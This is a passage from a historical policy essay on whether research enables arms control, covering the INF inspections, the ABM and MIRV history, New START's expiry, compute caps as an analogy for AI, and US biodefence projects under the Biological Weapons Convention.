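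With the fourth safeguard, the treaty led to detection research rather than the other way around. Kennedy promised to expand the detection network "as required", and senators who had voted for the treaty on that basis had reason to fund the expansion.

### Inspectors on the ground

For more than two decades after the 1963 treaty, the Soviet Union refused to let American arms inspectors onto its territory. This mattered less for missiles in silos, which the United States could count by satellite. But in the late 1970s the Soviet Union began deploying the SS-20, a medium-range missile whose launcher could move at night. When talks on these missiles began, the United States demanded the right to inspect any missile-related site at any time, and the Soviet Union refused.

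The American demand was partly a bluff. Coe and Vaynman report that the United States sometimes proposed inspections it would not have accepted itself, expecting the Soviet Union to refuse and take the blame. In 1984, during separate talks on chemical weapons, the Office of the Secretary of Defense supported unrestricted inspection of all military and government-owned sites. The Joint Chiefs, the State Department and the intelligence agencies objected that the United States should not propose what it could not accept.

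The bluff stopped working when Gorbachev became willing to accept intrusive inspections, which he proposed to Secretary of State George Shultz in April 1987. The chief Soviet negotiator, Yuli Vorontsov, said the American plan would take American inspectors only as far as the factory gate, while Moscow wanted to let them inside.

American officials now worried that Soviet inspectors in American factories might learn about stealth technology, radar and industrial methods, and the CIA recommended having no on-site inspection. Some officials called the original American position the "Fruit Loops" proposal, because it might have let Soviet inspectors into a breakfast cereal plant. In 1988 the director of the arms control agency, Major General William Burns, told Congress that inspections anywhere and at any time would put American security at unnecessary risk.

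The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of December 1987 banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Inspectors could visit the sites each side had declared, watch missiles being destroyed and keep a permanent post outside one factory in each country. The American post was at Votkinsk, where the Soviet Union had assembled the SS-20 and still assembled the SS-25, a longer-range missile that the treaty allowed. The two missiles had the same first stage. If the inspectors had opened every container, they would have learned whether it held an SS-20, but also a great deal about the SS-25.

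American engineers got around this problem with an X-ray machine called CargoScan, which could tell the two missiles apart by measuring the second stage through the container. In late 1983, just after the first round of talks collapsed, the Office of the Secretary of Defense had asked Sandia for ideas on monitoring factory gates, and the laboratory later built a full-scale site to test the equipment. Soviet officials remained wary even after the treaty was in force, and complained that the images covered several centimetres more of the missile than the agreement allowed.

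The Department of Defense created the On-Site Inspection Agency in January 1988 to carry out inspections and escort Soviet inspectors in the United States. Its officers included former military attachés and weapons specialists, and many of its sergeants were translators. According to a description of the Soviet inspectors' work reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists, a team landed at an agreed point of entry without saying which site it wanted to inspect. The team had up to 24 hours to name the site, and its hosts then had nine hours to take it there, which left little time to hide a missile. The inspectors could spend up to 24 hours comparing the number of weapons at the site with the number declared, and then wrote a report.

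In August 1988 the agency's first director, Roland Lajoie, led a team to the Kapustin Yar test site to watch the destruction of Soviet missiles. He recalled in *The INF Treaty* that the hosts gave his inspectors complete access during their preliminary inspection. According to Harahan's *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty* (1993), the Soviet Union destroyed the last of its 654 SS-20s there in May 1991. In all, the Soviet Union eliminated 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. A count from the 1990s, published by the Federation of American Scientists, lists 452 inspections by the agency, besides the permanent post at Votkinsk. The agency had also escorted 270 foreign teams at American sites.

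These figures show that two hostile militaries could inspect each other routinely, which many officials on both sides had doubted. They do not show that inspection would keep the treaty in force. The inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty provided. American intelligence later detected, without inspectors, that Russia had tested a forbidden missile. Washington publicly accused Russia in 2014 but could not make it comply, and the United States withdrew in 2019.

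### The trade-off between transparency and security

Coe and Vaynman argue that arms control is rare, even though rivals could save so much money by agreeing not to arm, because inspections can reveal too much. Fear of cheating doesn't fully explain this, since a government could prove its compliance by letting the other side look everywhere. Monitoring has to reveal enough to catch cheating without revealing enough to help the inspecting side in an arms race or a war.

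In their model, one state may arm in secret while another watches it. In each period the first state can invest in arms at a cost *k*, and the investment succeeds with probability *λ*. If it fails, the other state notices the attempt with probability *τ*. Let *S* be the value that the two states together save by having a deal, and *G* what the cheat gains from new arms compared with being caught and punished. The discount factor *δ*, which is less than one, is the weight that each state gives to the next period relative to this one. The first state can be trusted to comply only if

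*δ*[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)]*S* ≥ *δλG* − *k*

The left side is the largest reward the watching state can offer for compliance, multiplied by the chance that cheating would end it, and the right side is the temptation to cheat. If satellites and other remote methods make *τ* high enough, the rivals can sign a "closed" deal that needs no inspectors. If not, they need an "open" deal with inspections, which must also meet a second condition: what the inspectors learn must not make an attack or a new arms build-up more attractive to their government than keeping the deal.

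A simpler example with invented numbers shows how the two requirements can conflict. Suppose a cheat gains 10 if undetected and loses 30 if caught, so cheating is no longer worthwhile once the chance of detection reaches 25 percent. If each yearly inspection has a 5 percent chance of finding the violation, the inspecting side needs six inspections to deter cheating (1 − 0.95⁶ is about 26 percent). Suppose also that the inspecting side values the deal at 20 and an attack at 7, but that each inspection reveals enough to make an attack worth 3 more. After five inspections an attack is worth 22, more than the deal, so the inspected side can safely allow only four, and no number of inspections satisfies both governments.

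| Situation | Inspections needed | Inspections safe to allow | Is a deal possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 6 | 4 | No |
| Remote sensors add a separate 10% chance of detection | 4 | 4 | Yes |
| Each inspection adds 2 to the value of an attack, not 3 | 6 | 6 | Yes |

Research can therefore help in two ways. Vela improved detection from a distance, while CargoScan reduced what inspectors learned about permitted missiles.

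The model explains the general shape of the 1963 treaty well. A complete ban needed inspectors, whom Moscow saw as a threat to its missiles, while a limited ban did not. The limited ban also left underground tests legal, so each side could learn much of what it wanted without cheating. That lowered *G* and made imperfect detection good enough. The American promise to stay ready to resume testing lowered *G* further, because a violator could expect a quick response.

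This explanation accounts less well for the deadlock between seven visits and three. A government that can safely allow three visits can probably allow seven, especially if it chooses the routes and escorts the visitors. Domestic politics on both sides seems to explain the remaining gap of four visits better.

Coe and Vaynman argue that both governments came to see the trade-off as mild in the case of the INF Treaty. The Americans settled for inspections that protected their most sensitive sites. The Soviet view changed through an argument between politicians and the military. At a Politburo meeting in August 1986, the chief of the general staff, Sergei Akhromeyev, objected that inspections of Soviet forces in Europe would expose their weakness and disorganisation. The politicians overruled him because they had concluded that the military was trying to avoid embarrassment more than to protect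 the country.

The model also fits some cases that don't involve nuclear weapons. Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships, which took years to build in open shipyards, but not military aircraft, which were hard to tell from civilian ones. Britain opposed inspections partly because they would have shown how little it had in its stores. In the 1990s Iraq obstructed inspectors who wanted to enter Saddam Hussein's palaces, although it had stopped its weapons programmes by 1996. Saddam feared that the visits would help the United States to overthrow him, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams.

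### Research or political will

Coe and Vaynman's best evidence that technology caused an agreement comes from comparing two negotiations. In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on missiles and bombers, but neither it nor the Soviet Union would accept the inspections the freeze needed. In 1972 the two countries agreed to limit missiles. Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites, and point out that the agreement limited silos and submarines, which satellites could see, rather than the missiles themselves.

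This detail is persuasive evidence that detection shaped the agreement's terms, but less persuasive evidence that detection made the agreement possible. American satellites had been photographing the Soviet Union since 1960, so the technology already existed in 1964, though it had improved by 1972. The Soviet Union was also far behind in missiles in 1964, and a freeze would have kept it there. By 1972 it had caught up and had less reason to refuse.

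The later history of test bans is even harder to reconcile with the view that research leads to treaties. By 1973, a resolution before the U.S. Senate cited significant progress in identifying underground tests and called for negotiations on a complete ban. According to the ARPA history, many people who followed Vela thought by then that the technical work was largely finished and that the remaining decisions were political. Yet countries did not conclude a complete ban until 1996, and the United States has never ratified it.

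Vela's managers may share a little of the blame. Jack Ruina, ARPA's director from 1961 to 1963, later said that the agency had not pushed hard enough for a ban on underground tests or opened its data to enough people. Spurgeon Keeny, an arms control official, complained that Vela had become "a business in itself". Policymakers received many results but no clear proposal for using them. Stephen Lukasik, who ran ARPA in the early 1970s, replied that the agency's job was to explore new technology, not to design working systems.

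Governments also signed some agreements without good means of checking them. The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspections, and the chiefs thought some violations of the 1963 treaty would go undetected. The cases suggest that political leaders decided whether to seek an agreement, while detection research did more to determine what it could cover. Vaynman has since given politics a larger role. According to New Books Network, her book *Enemies in Agreement* (2026) argues that uncertainty caused by domestic change, such as a new leader, can make arms control possible.

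It is hard to separate the effect of detection research from that of political will, because leaders who want a treaty also fund the research. Eisenhower's government funded Vela while it was negotiating a test ban, so the research and the treaty could both have come from the same wish to stop testing. The most useful evidence would be government records showing that a government changed its position because of a technical result nobody had ordered for the negotiations. The United States partly meets this standard, since it reduced its demand from 20 inspections to seven and new earthquake data came before some of the cuts. But the data came from a programme created for the talks, and Kennedy had other reasons to compromise.

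The available evidence suggests that the Soviet Union accepted inspections under the INF Treaty for political reasons, though historians would need Soviet records to show whether the X-ray machine changed anyone's mind. The Politburo overruled Akhromeyev in August 1986, and a month later the Soviet Union accepted its first inspections of military exercises under a European agreement signed in Stockholm. Sandia had only begun work on specific designs for monitoring a factory gate that year. By 1987 the Soviet Union was offering more access than the United States wanted. Soviet inspectors could demand the same access at a plant in Utah that American inspectors had at Votkinsk, so the research may have done as much to make inspection acceptable to the Americans as to the Soviet Union.

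## Whether arms agreements limited the nuclear competition or redirected it

An agreement that both sides can verify may still leave them free to compete in whatever it does not cover. The first American proposal for controlling nuclear weapons tried to cover everything, but it failed. Later US-Soviet agreements limited some weapons but not others.

### The Baruch Plan

Early in 1946 a committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal proposed an international authority that would control the world's uranium and do all dangerous nuclear work itself. The committee left out enforcement to avoid suggesting that it mistrusted the Soviet Union. President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the idea to the United Nations. According to OSTI, the US Energy Department's scientific information office, Baruch insisted on "immediate and certain" punishment for violators, with no veto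 in the Security Council. The United States would destroy its bombs only once the authority could ensure that nobody else could build one (Carnegie Endowment, 2005).

Baruch presented the plan on 14 June. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed a ban on nuclear weapons instead. The Americans wanted controls in place before they gave up their bombs, while the Soviet Union wanted a ban first. In December the UN's atomic energy commission approved Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Soviet Union had a veto in the Security Council, so the plan went no further.

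Boudreaux's group blames the failure of international control on terms that would have locked in American dominance. According to Hatz, *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) also blames Cold War tension, worries about sovereignty, too much secrecy and domestic political manoeuvring. A simpler explanation is that Stalin would have refused any plan. In August 1945 he had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb. Forty years later, Gromyko was certain that Stalin would not have given up the bomb, and that Stalin had expected Truman to keep his bombs too.

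Soviet cables described in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* fit this last explanation best. In October 1946 a scientific adviser warned Moscow that its position looked weak because it seemed to reject inspection altogether. In November the foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, reported that the Americans were attacking the Soviet position on this point, and Stalin approved a proposal for international inspection bodies. He was improving his public case while work on the bomb continued. Better terms would probably not have saved the plan, although the United States never tested this by offering the first concession.

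### McNamara's case against missile defence

In the mid-1960s the Soviet Union began building missile defences around Moscow, which put pressure on President Johnson to build an American system. Defense Secretary McNamara thought a large one would be futile. He reasoned from "assured destruction", the ability to absorb a surprise attack and still destroy the attacker's society. In his *"Mutual Deterrence" Speech* (1967), McNamara said that American forces on alert carried more than 2,200 nuclear weapons, and that 400 of them could destroy over a third of the Soviet population and half of Soviet industry.

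Neither country would let the other's defences take this ability away. If a defence stops half of the incoming warheads, the attacker can restore the threat by firing twice as many, and both countries have spent money only to end up where they started. McNamara called this the "action-reaction phenomenon", according to University of Toronto Libraries' *18 September 1967*. He had made the argument to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, over lunch at a summit in Glassboro, New Jersey, in June 1967. A caption from the National Security Archive describes Kosygin as bemused. Kosygin had no authority to bargain, and Soviet leaders wanted to catch up in missiles before they negotiated.

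McNamara announced a missile defence system in the same September speech that people remember as the classic case against missile defence. The newspaper report *U.S. to Build Missile Defense but Still Wants Arms Controls* described a "thin" system, costing $5 billion, against a possible Chinese attack in the mid-1970s. The announcement was already planned by early August, when Rostow (1967) mentioned it in *Memorandum From the President's Special Assistant (Rostow) to President Johnson*. Johnson feared that conservatives would punish him if he held back while Moscow built its own defences, so he and McNamara wanted an agreement that bound both countries.

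### The bargain of 1972

President Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed that agreement in Moscow in May 1972. The ABM Treaty allowed each country two missile defence sites, which they later reduced to one each. A separate five-year Interim Agreement froze the number of missile launchers. Kieninger (2016), in *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels*, gives the ceilings as 1,607 land-based and 740 submarine missiles for the Soviet Union, against 1,054 and 656 for the United States.

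The Interim Agreement did not limit how many warheads each missile could carry, and Nixon's aides used this to defend its unequal ceilings on missiles. Kissinger's deputy, Alexander Haig, wrote to Ronald Reagan, then governor of California, that American missiles would carry about 5,900 warheads and Soviet missiles 3,700.

### Why multiple warheads escaped

Johnson approved the development of multiple warheads in January 1965, partly to overwhelm Soviet missile defences. The Joint Chiefs pressed McNamara to speed up the work. McNamara had recommended money for the new missiles in earlier budgets, but he came to oppose the work because he expected the Soviet Union to copy whatever the United States built.

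A ban on missiles with multiple warheads had to come before countries finished testing them. Satellites or radar could detect flight tests, but after testing ended, nobody could tell from outside how many warheads a missile carried. The United States made its first test in August 1968. By June 1969 it had tested its Minuteman missiles seven times, and it planned 21 more tests over the next year.

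That month Gerard Smith, the head of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, proposed that both countries freeze their arsenals, with no new launchers, missile defences or multiple warheads. He warned that an agreement that left some weapons out would "divert the arms race into the permitted channels". His agency predicted that the Soviet Union could have missiles with up to eight warheads each by 1978. Defense Secretary Laird agreed in June that a ban on multiple warheads would benefit the United States, but he changed his mind by September, arguing that Washington could not monitor Soviet missile defences well enough. The Joint Chiefs objected that a pause in testing would mean trusting an unpredictable adversary. Nixon forbade Smith to put the proposal to the Soviet Union.

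The Senate wanted a halt to MIRVs, missiles that carry several warheads aimed at separate targets. In April 1970 the White House proposed a ban that Kieninger argues it had designed to fail. The proposal prohibited testing and deployment but not production, and required on-site inspections that Moscow was sure to refuse. Kissinger's own scientific advisers thought inspectors were unnecessary. The Soviet counter-offer prohibited production and deployment but not testing, and required no inspections. Each side's proposal allowed what that side most needed to do. The Americans had nearly completed their tests and could have kept building warheads, while the Soviet Union had yet to begin testing and could have done so. The United States finished its tests by that summer, and the chance of a ban on testing alone was gone.

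Kieninger gives strong evidence that the White House and the Pentagon blocked a ban. It is less clear that they could have reached one with Moscow, since he concedes that nobody knows whether the Soviets would have accepted Smith's proposal.

The Soviet Union tested its own multiple warheads in 1973 and began deploying them the next year. Kissinger now feared "a first strike world again". He proposed that the Soviet Union stop testing them on land-based missiles while the United States kept those it had, and privately admitted that the proposal was so cynical it embarrassed him. Brezhnev refused. In November 1974 he and President Gerald Ford agreed to limit each side to 1,320 launchers with multiple warheads, more than either had.

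In the table, the 1972 warhead figures are Haig's and the 1990 figures come from the data the two governments exchanged for START I.

| | US, 1972 | US, 1990 | Soviet Union, 1972 | Soviet Union, 1990 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-range missile launchers | 1,710 | 1,672 | 2,347 | 2,338 |
| Missile warheads | about 5,900 | 8,210 | about 3,700 | 9,416 |

The number of launchers hardly changed over eighteen years, while the number of Soviet missile warheads grew to about two and a half times what it had been. The United States had left warheads unrestricted because it was ahead, but by 1990 it had fallen behind.

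### What Pentagon officials wanted from the talks

Maurer finds a similar search for advantage in the talks on missile defence. Laird and his deputy, David Packard, believed that American electronics and computing would eventually produce a far better defence than anything the Soviet Union could build. In March 1969 Laird proposed Safeguard, a system with a dozen sites. Its first phase survived in the Senate that August only because Vice President Spiro Agnew broke a 50–50 tie.

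After that vote, Laird and Packard doubted that Congress would pay for more than two sites and began to favour a treaty that would hold the Soviet Union to the same level. The United States proposed very low limits in April 1970, and the Soviet Union accepted the idea. But that summer's Senate debate suggested that Congress might pay for more sites if they protected missile silos. The Pentagon then demanded four American sites for every Soviet one, and later proposed that the United States have thousands of short-range interceptors while the Soviet Union kept its single site at Moscow. Nixon and Kissinger concluded that the Soviet Union would accept only equal limits.

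Laird and Packard got a treaty that permitted some testing of missile defences, research on new kinds of defence and withdrawal on grounds of "supreme interests". They accepted a higher risk of Soviet cheating so that the American programme could continue, although a complete ban would have been easier to verify. President George W. Bush announced the American withdrawal in December 2001, when supporters of missile defence thought the technology was ready.

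This is persuasive evidence of motive because Laird and Packard's position followed what Congress would fund. An official who thought missile defence destabilising would have had no reason to ask for more sites when Senate support grew. Kissinger gives a similar account in TIME's *The Detente Dilemma*, recalling that the Pentagon had been wary of the talks until it saw them as a way to close the gap that budget cuts were opening. According to Kieninger, Packard also wrote to Kissinger in July 1970 that multiple warheads would be easier to justify to Congress if the Soviet Union kept a small missile defence. Packard needed some Soviet defences to remain because they were the public reason for the warheads.

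Smith and Secretary of State William Rogers also shaped the treaty. They supported limits on missile defences because they thought such defences were dangerous, and the final text set equal numerical limits for both countries. Maurer thinks the treaty lasted because people with different aims could all support it. Smith's side got immediate limits, and Laird's side kept its options for later. Maurer has much less evidence about Soviet motives than about American ones.

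### Whether the build-up would have been larger

Defenders of the agreements can answer that the number of warheads would have grown faster without them. Some American intelligence projections for the mid-1980s were as high as 14,000 Soviet warheads on land-based missiles, but in 1990 the Soviet Union declared 6,612. One reason for the difference may be SALT II, a 1979 treaty that limited the largest Soviet missiles to ten warheads each. The Senate never approved it, but both countries largely kept to its limits until 1986. The 308 largest missiles could have carried more than ten warheads each, and ten extra on each would have added 3,080.

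This comparison probably exaggerates what the treaty achieved, because American estimates of future Soviet forces had often been too high. The limit of ten warheads is better evidence, because the Soviet Union could physically have exceeded it. We would still need Soviet planning documents to know whether it intended to.

The case that the ABM Treaty limited the competition is stronger. The Soviet Union kept about 100 interceptors around Moscow and built no nationwide system. The United States opened one Safeguard site, in North Dakota, in 1975 and closed it within months. Congress might have stopped Safeguard anyway, so the treaty may have done more to limit Soviet defences than American ones. START II, signed in 1993, would have left land-based missiles with one warhead each. It had not taken effect when the United States left the ABM Treaty in June 2002, and Russia responded the next day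 by abandoning START II. According to Nukestrat's *To MIRV or Not to MIRV*, the Pentagon then considered keeping multiple warheads on its 500 Minuteman missiles.

The United States, however, kept deploying multiple warheads even though the treaty kept Soviet defences small. This counts against one part of McNamara's argument, that it wanted them mainly to get through those defences. The need to cover more targets, which the Pentagon's research director had admitted to, explains the deployments better.

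### The reductions

The United States has published its stockpile totals for the peak and 1991. The other figures are estimates, mostly by the Federation of American Scientists. The 2025 column leaves out retired warheads awaiting dismantlement.

| | Peak | 1991 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 31,255 (1967) | 19,008 | about 3,700 |
| Soviet Union, then Russia | about 40,000 (1986) | about 30,000 | about 4,300 |

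The total number of American nuclear warheads peaked five years before the 1972 agreements. It fell in the 1970s even as the number of long-range warheads grew, because the United States was retiring older and shorter-range weapons that the agreements did not cover.

The steepest American cuts also came largely without a treaty. In September 1991, after a failed coup in Moscow, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw nearly all its short-range nuclear weapons from ships and foreign bases and destroy many of them. Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar steps eight days later. General Colin Powell, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, later recalled that he had already proposed scrapping nuclear artillery and that the Pentagon's civilian policy staff had opposed him. Neither group was consistently more restrained, since in 1969 the civilians had wanted to give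 up a weapon and the chiefs had resisted.

By 1994 the American stockpile had fallen below 11,000 warheads. START I, which limited each side to 6,000 long-range warheads under its counting rules, took effect only that December, so the end of the Cold War explains more of the fall than treaty obligations do. But START I made the cuts in long-range forces binding and, unlike the 1972 agreement, limited warheads as well as launchers.

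### Paying to dismantle Soviet weapons

When the Soviet Union broke up, its nuclear weapons were in four new countries that could hardly afford to guard or destroy them. Senators Sam Nunn, a Democrat, and Richard Lugar, a Republican, proposed that the Pentagon help pay. The Senate agreed by 86 votes to 8 in November 1991, and Congress let the Pentagon use up to $400 million of its existing budget. The Bush administration had not asked for the programme, and the Pentagon was slow to spend money it would otherwise have used on its own forces.

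The programme grew under President Bill Clinton and cost roughly $8 billion over two decades. The Pentagon credits it with helping to deactivate more than 7,600 warheads and destroy about 900 land-based missiles, 155 bombers and 33 missile submarines. Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus had inherited more than 3,000 long-range warheads, and by the end of 1996 they had sent them all to Russia.

Auditors found serious waste. In 2002 the Pentagon's inspector general reported that the department had spent about $95 million on a plant to destroy rocket fuel before learning that Russia had already used the fuel to launch satellites. Critics also argued that the aid let Russia spend more of its own money on new weapons. Russia would have had to destroy many of the missiles under START I anyway, so the programme does not deserve credit for all of them. Its effect is clearest in the other three countries,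 where American money and security promises helped persuade new governments to give the weapons up.

In 2012 Russia announced that it would not renew the agreement behind the Nunn–Lugar programme, saying it could now pay for the work itself. The agreement lapsed in June 2013, and Russia ended most of the remaining cooperation on nuclear security late in 2014. The programme removed weapons instead of redirecting the competition, but it depended on a rival too poor to refuse foreign help.

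### Since New START expired

New START, signed in 2010, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers each. Russia suspended its participation in 2023 but said it would keep to the limits. The treaty allowed only one extension, which the two countries had already used, and it expired on 5 February 2026.

Russia offered to observe the warhead limits for another year if the United States did the same, but says it received no answer, according to Soha's *Nga cảnh báo khoảng trống nguy hiểm trong kiểm soát vũ khí* (2026). Washington wants any new agreement to include China. Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mentioned a reported handshake deal between the United States and Russia to do nothing drastic for six months while they talked. In September, Kimball found that the Trump administration had failed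 to engage constructively with either Russia or China. By October, the Russian newspaper Kommersant was reporting that the United States and Russia had no treaty limits, no unwritten understanding and no negotiations.

On 19 November Presidents Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen and declared that nuclear war must never be fought. They promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no timetable and announced no arms control talks, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). The United States or Russia could still expand quickly by putting more warheads on missiles it already has, because the ban on multiple warheads never took effect.

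### Limiting one input to AI

The best sign that an agreement redirected a competition is that it sped up work on weapons it did not cover. Multiple warheads do not quite meet this test, because both countries had already begun work on them when the 1972 Interim Agreement failed to stop them. Cruise missiles meet it better, because soon after the Moscow summit Laird asked Congress for money to develop a long-range cruise missile for submarines, which the agreement did not limit. He also made his support for the agreements conditional on funds for a new submarine and a new bomber.

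Redirecting the competition can still be worthwhile. Schelling wanted arms control to move countries towards weapons that could survive an attack, so he would have welcomed an agreement that pushed missiles from silos to submarines. The fault in 1972 was allowing accurate, multiple-warhead missiles in silos, which gave both sides more reason to strike first.

Several proposals for AI would limit one input, usually advanced chips, because they are scarce and relatively easy to control. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, lists other inputs, including data, electricity, skilled engineers and capital. What a limit counts matters as much as it did for missiles. Ferguson suggests that the computing power a given sum buys may double every 12 to 16 months. If so, a country that obeyed a fixed cap on spending could buy 8 to 16 times as much compute after four years.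 The cap would leave compute free to grow, as a cap on launchers leaves the number of warheads free to grow.

A cap on compute itself would close that gap but would not limit improvements in training methods. Suppose that compute and the efficiency of training methods each double every year, so that their product, a rough measure of what a developer can train, grows fourfold. If a cap holds compute constant and efficiency keeps doubling, the product only doubles each year, and the agreement has restrained the competition. If developers move their money and staff into research on methods and efficiency grows fourfold a year, the product grows as fast as it did without the cap, and the agreement has only redirected the competition. This could be worse than having no cap, because better methods might let small groups train dangerous models with too few chips for the agreement to cover.

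Negotiators would therefore need to measure efficiency before and after a cap, and revise the cap as efficiency improves. They would also have to decide early whether to limit the most likely substitute, automated AI research. Kimball quotes a July 2026 warning by leading technologists that developers "could be close to automating AI research". If AI systems can greatly speed up the search for better methods, leaving them out of an agreement could repeat the mistake of failing to limit multiple warheads.

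Governments may prefer to leave such gaps. Maurer's rules for competitive arms control, as NPEC summarises them, say that the United States should not limit military technologies in which it has a decisive lead. An American official who followed that rule would resist a cap on compute while the United States led in chips. But Laird changed his position when Congress would not pay for more sites, and American data centre construction could face a similar obstacle. Ferguson reports that local opposition blocked or delayed at least 48 data centre projects, worth $156 billion, in 2025. If voters stop the United States from building more data centres, its defence officials may begin to want a treaty that also stops China from building them.

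## Whether research into a banned weapon protects the ban

The Biological Weapons Convention also left a gap by allowing research on defending against the weapons it bans. A laboratory needs the pathogen to develop a vaccine, and it has to study how an enemy might use the pathogen to tell whether the vaccine would work in a war. The ban in Article I therefore depends on purpose, and countries may keep biological agents only of types and in quantities that they can justify for protective or other peaceful uses. Nixon's 1969 order had likewise allowed whatever research into offensive methods was necessary for defence, without saying what that included.

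In December 1975 Brent Scowcroft, President Ford's national security adviser, issued narrower guidelines that allowed studies of American vulnerability and work on equipment such as masks and detectors. According to Tucker, in *Biological Threat Assessment*, the guidelines did not authorise creating new pathogens or new ways of turning pathogens into weapons. For about two decades the programme was fairly open, and Congress received detailed annual reports on it. In 1989 the commander of the Army's infectious disease institute at Fort Detrick told a Senate committee that the convention prohibited research to make microbes more virulent or easier to spread.

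### What the United States did not know about the Soviet programme

The Soviet Union signed the convention and then ran the largest biological weapons programme in history, and for years the United States could not be sure the programme existed. This is very good evidence for the view that defensive research should go further than Scowcroft allowed.

In April 1979 anthrax broke out in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 68 people. *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton, 2001) traces how American agencies interpreted the outbreak. The first report appeared that October in a Russian émigré newspaper in West Germany, and the CIA thought the evidence too thin to blame the outbreak on a weapon. Early in 1980 analysts went back to satellite images and intercepted messages from the previous spring. They found signs that there had been roadblocks and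 decontamination trucks around a military site called Compound 19, and that the Soviet defence minister had visited the city. In a memorandum from about that time, the CIA called the evidence circumstantial but "compelling".

The agencies still disagreed about what the accident meant. The State Department's 1980 *Intelligence Assessment* reports that most members of an intelligence committee thought it highly probable that the site still had an active weapons programme. The State Department accepted that the accident involved weapon stocks, but did not accept that anyone could show current production.

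Moscow blamed contaminated meat for the 1979 anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk. The CIA asked Matthew Meselson, the Harvard biologist who had sent Kissinger papers against biological weapons in 1969, to review the evidence, and he doubted the agency's account. As late as 1989 he told a Senate hearing that the evidence supported the Soviet explanation. The dispute lasted until after the Soviet Union collapsed. In 1992 the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted that the anthrax had come from a military weapons facility. Meselson then took a team to the city and plotted where the victims had been. He reported in *The Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak of 1979* (1994) that most had lived or worked in a narrow zone downwind of the facility.

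Even then the two sides disagreed about how much had escaped. Meselson estimated at most a gram, which might have come from defensive research. American weapons experts thought it must have been pounds. The convention permits only quantities that have a peaceful justification, so they were also disagreeing about whether the accident proved a violation.

American accusations in the 1980s understated the Soviet biological weapons programme. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, the organisation that ran much of the programme, described a far larger effort after he defected. One plant in Kazakhstan could produce an estimated 300 tons of anthrax in 220 days, and American officials did not learn the plant's full extent until they visited in 1995.

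The secret Soviet biological weapons programme is a strong reason to have vaccines, detectors and scientists who understand the diseases, but a weaker reason to copy an enemy's weapons. Defectors and Yeltsin exposed the programme, not American experiments. Existing knowledge did help to explain the 1979 anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk. American analysts had assumed that some victims ate infected meat, because people kept dying for nearly two months. Researchers then rediscovered studies from the 1950s showing that inhaled anthrax can take weeks to cause symptoms, so a single release could account for all the deaths.

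American research may also have given Soviet officials a reason to continue their own programme. Wampler suggests that they came to suspect the United States had never stopped, because Nixon's order left room for studying offensive methods and Senate investigators revealed in 1975 that the CIA had kept a forbidden stockpile. But the Soviet Union had set up Biopreparat by 1974, so the Senate's findings cannot have prompted its creation.

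### Three secret projects

In the late 1990s, as American officials grew more worried about terrorism, the Pentagon and the CIA began secret studies that Tucker thinks clearly exceeded Scowcroft's limits. Congress did not hear of the change, and even the National Security Council staff did not know about all of the work. The New York Times revealed three of the projects on 4 September 2001. In *United States biodefense, international law, and the problem of intent*, the legal scholar Christian Enemark compares each of the three with the wording of Article I, but cautions that the journalists who revealed the projects were the only public source on them.

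| Project | Sponsor | What it involved | Enemark's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear Vision | CIA | Building and testing a copy of a Soviet bomblet, with harmless contents | Most likely to be a breach |
| Bacchus | Defense Threat Reduction Agency | Building a small production plant from commercial equipment, to see whether anyone would notice | Questionable at best |
| Jefferson | Defense Intelligence Agency | Reproducing a modified Russian strain of anthrax, to check the American vaccine against it | Closest to permissible |

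The Bush administration said all three were legal because their purpose was defensive. That argument works for the first paragraph of Article I, which covers agents and permits them for protective purposes. The second paragraph covers weapons and equipment "designed" to deliver agents for hostile purposes, and makes no exception for defence. Enemark compares such equipment to a rifle, which is designed to fire bullets even if its owner uses it to stir paint. James Leonard, who led the American team that negotiated the convention, said the negotiators had meant to rule out delivery devices built for defence. Otherwise any country could build every part of a weapon and call it defensive.

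American officials had argued about this before the bomblet tests. Some government legal experts considered the tests lawful as long as their purpose was not offensive, and they could have cited American criminal law, which exempts delivery systems built for peaceful purposes. Other officials objected that a bomb was a bomb whatever its purpose. The critics' reading of the treaty is better, because a copy of a Soviet bomblet has to work like the original to be useful for testing.

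The projects also weakened a small confidence-building measure, the annual declarations that members of the convention had made about their biological activities since the 1980s. The United States presented its own declarations as a model, but it had left out all three projects. Tucker thinks that if Iran had done the same work in secret, Washington would almost certainly have accused it of a violation. Enemark found something close to that double standard in a 2005 State Department report, which cited published Chinese studies of airborne microbes as part of its case that China had an offensive programme.

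Tucker calls the wider problem a "biological security dilemma". Governments cannot see each other's intentions, so each judges the others by what their laboratories could do. When one country studies a possible weapon to defend itself, its rivals begin similar studies in case it succeeds. Each programme then seems to justify the others. Tucker's account is plausible, but he gives no example of a country that started a weapons programme because of the American projects, and the damage to American credibility is easier to show.

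Project Jefferson is the most defensible of the three. Russian scientists had already made the strain and published their results, but Moscow would not share the strain. Testing a vaccine against a pathogen that exists is different from inventing one because a terrorist might think of it. Tucker doubts that analysts can predict which pathogens an enemy would invent, since they tend to assume the enemy would approach the problem as they do.

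### The anthrax letters

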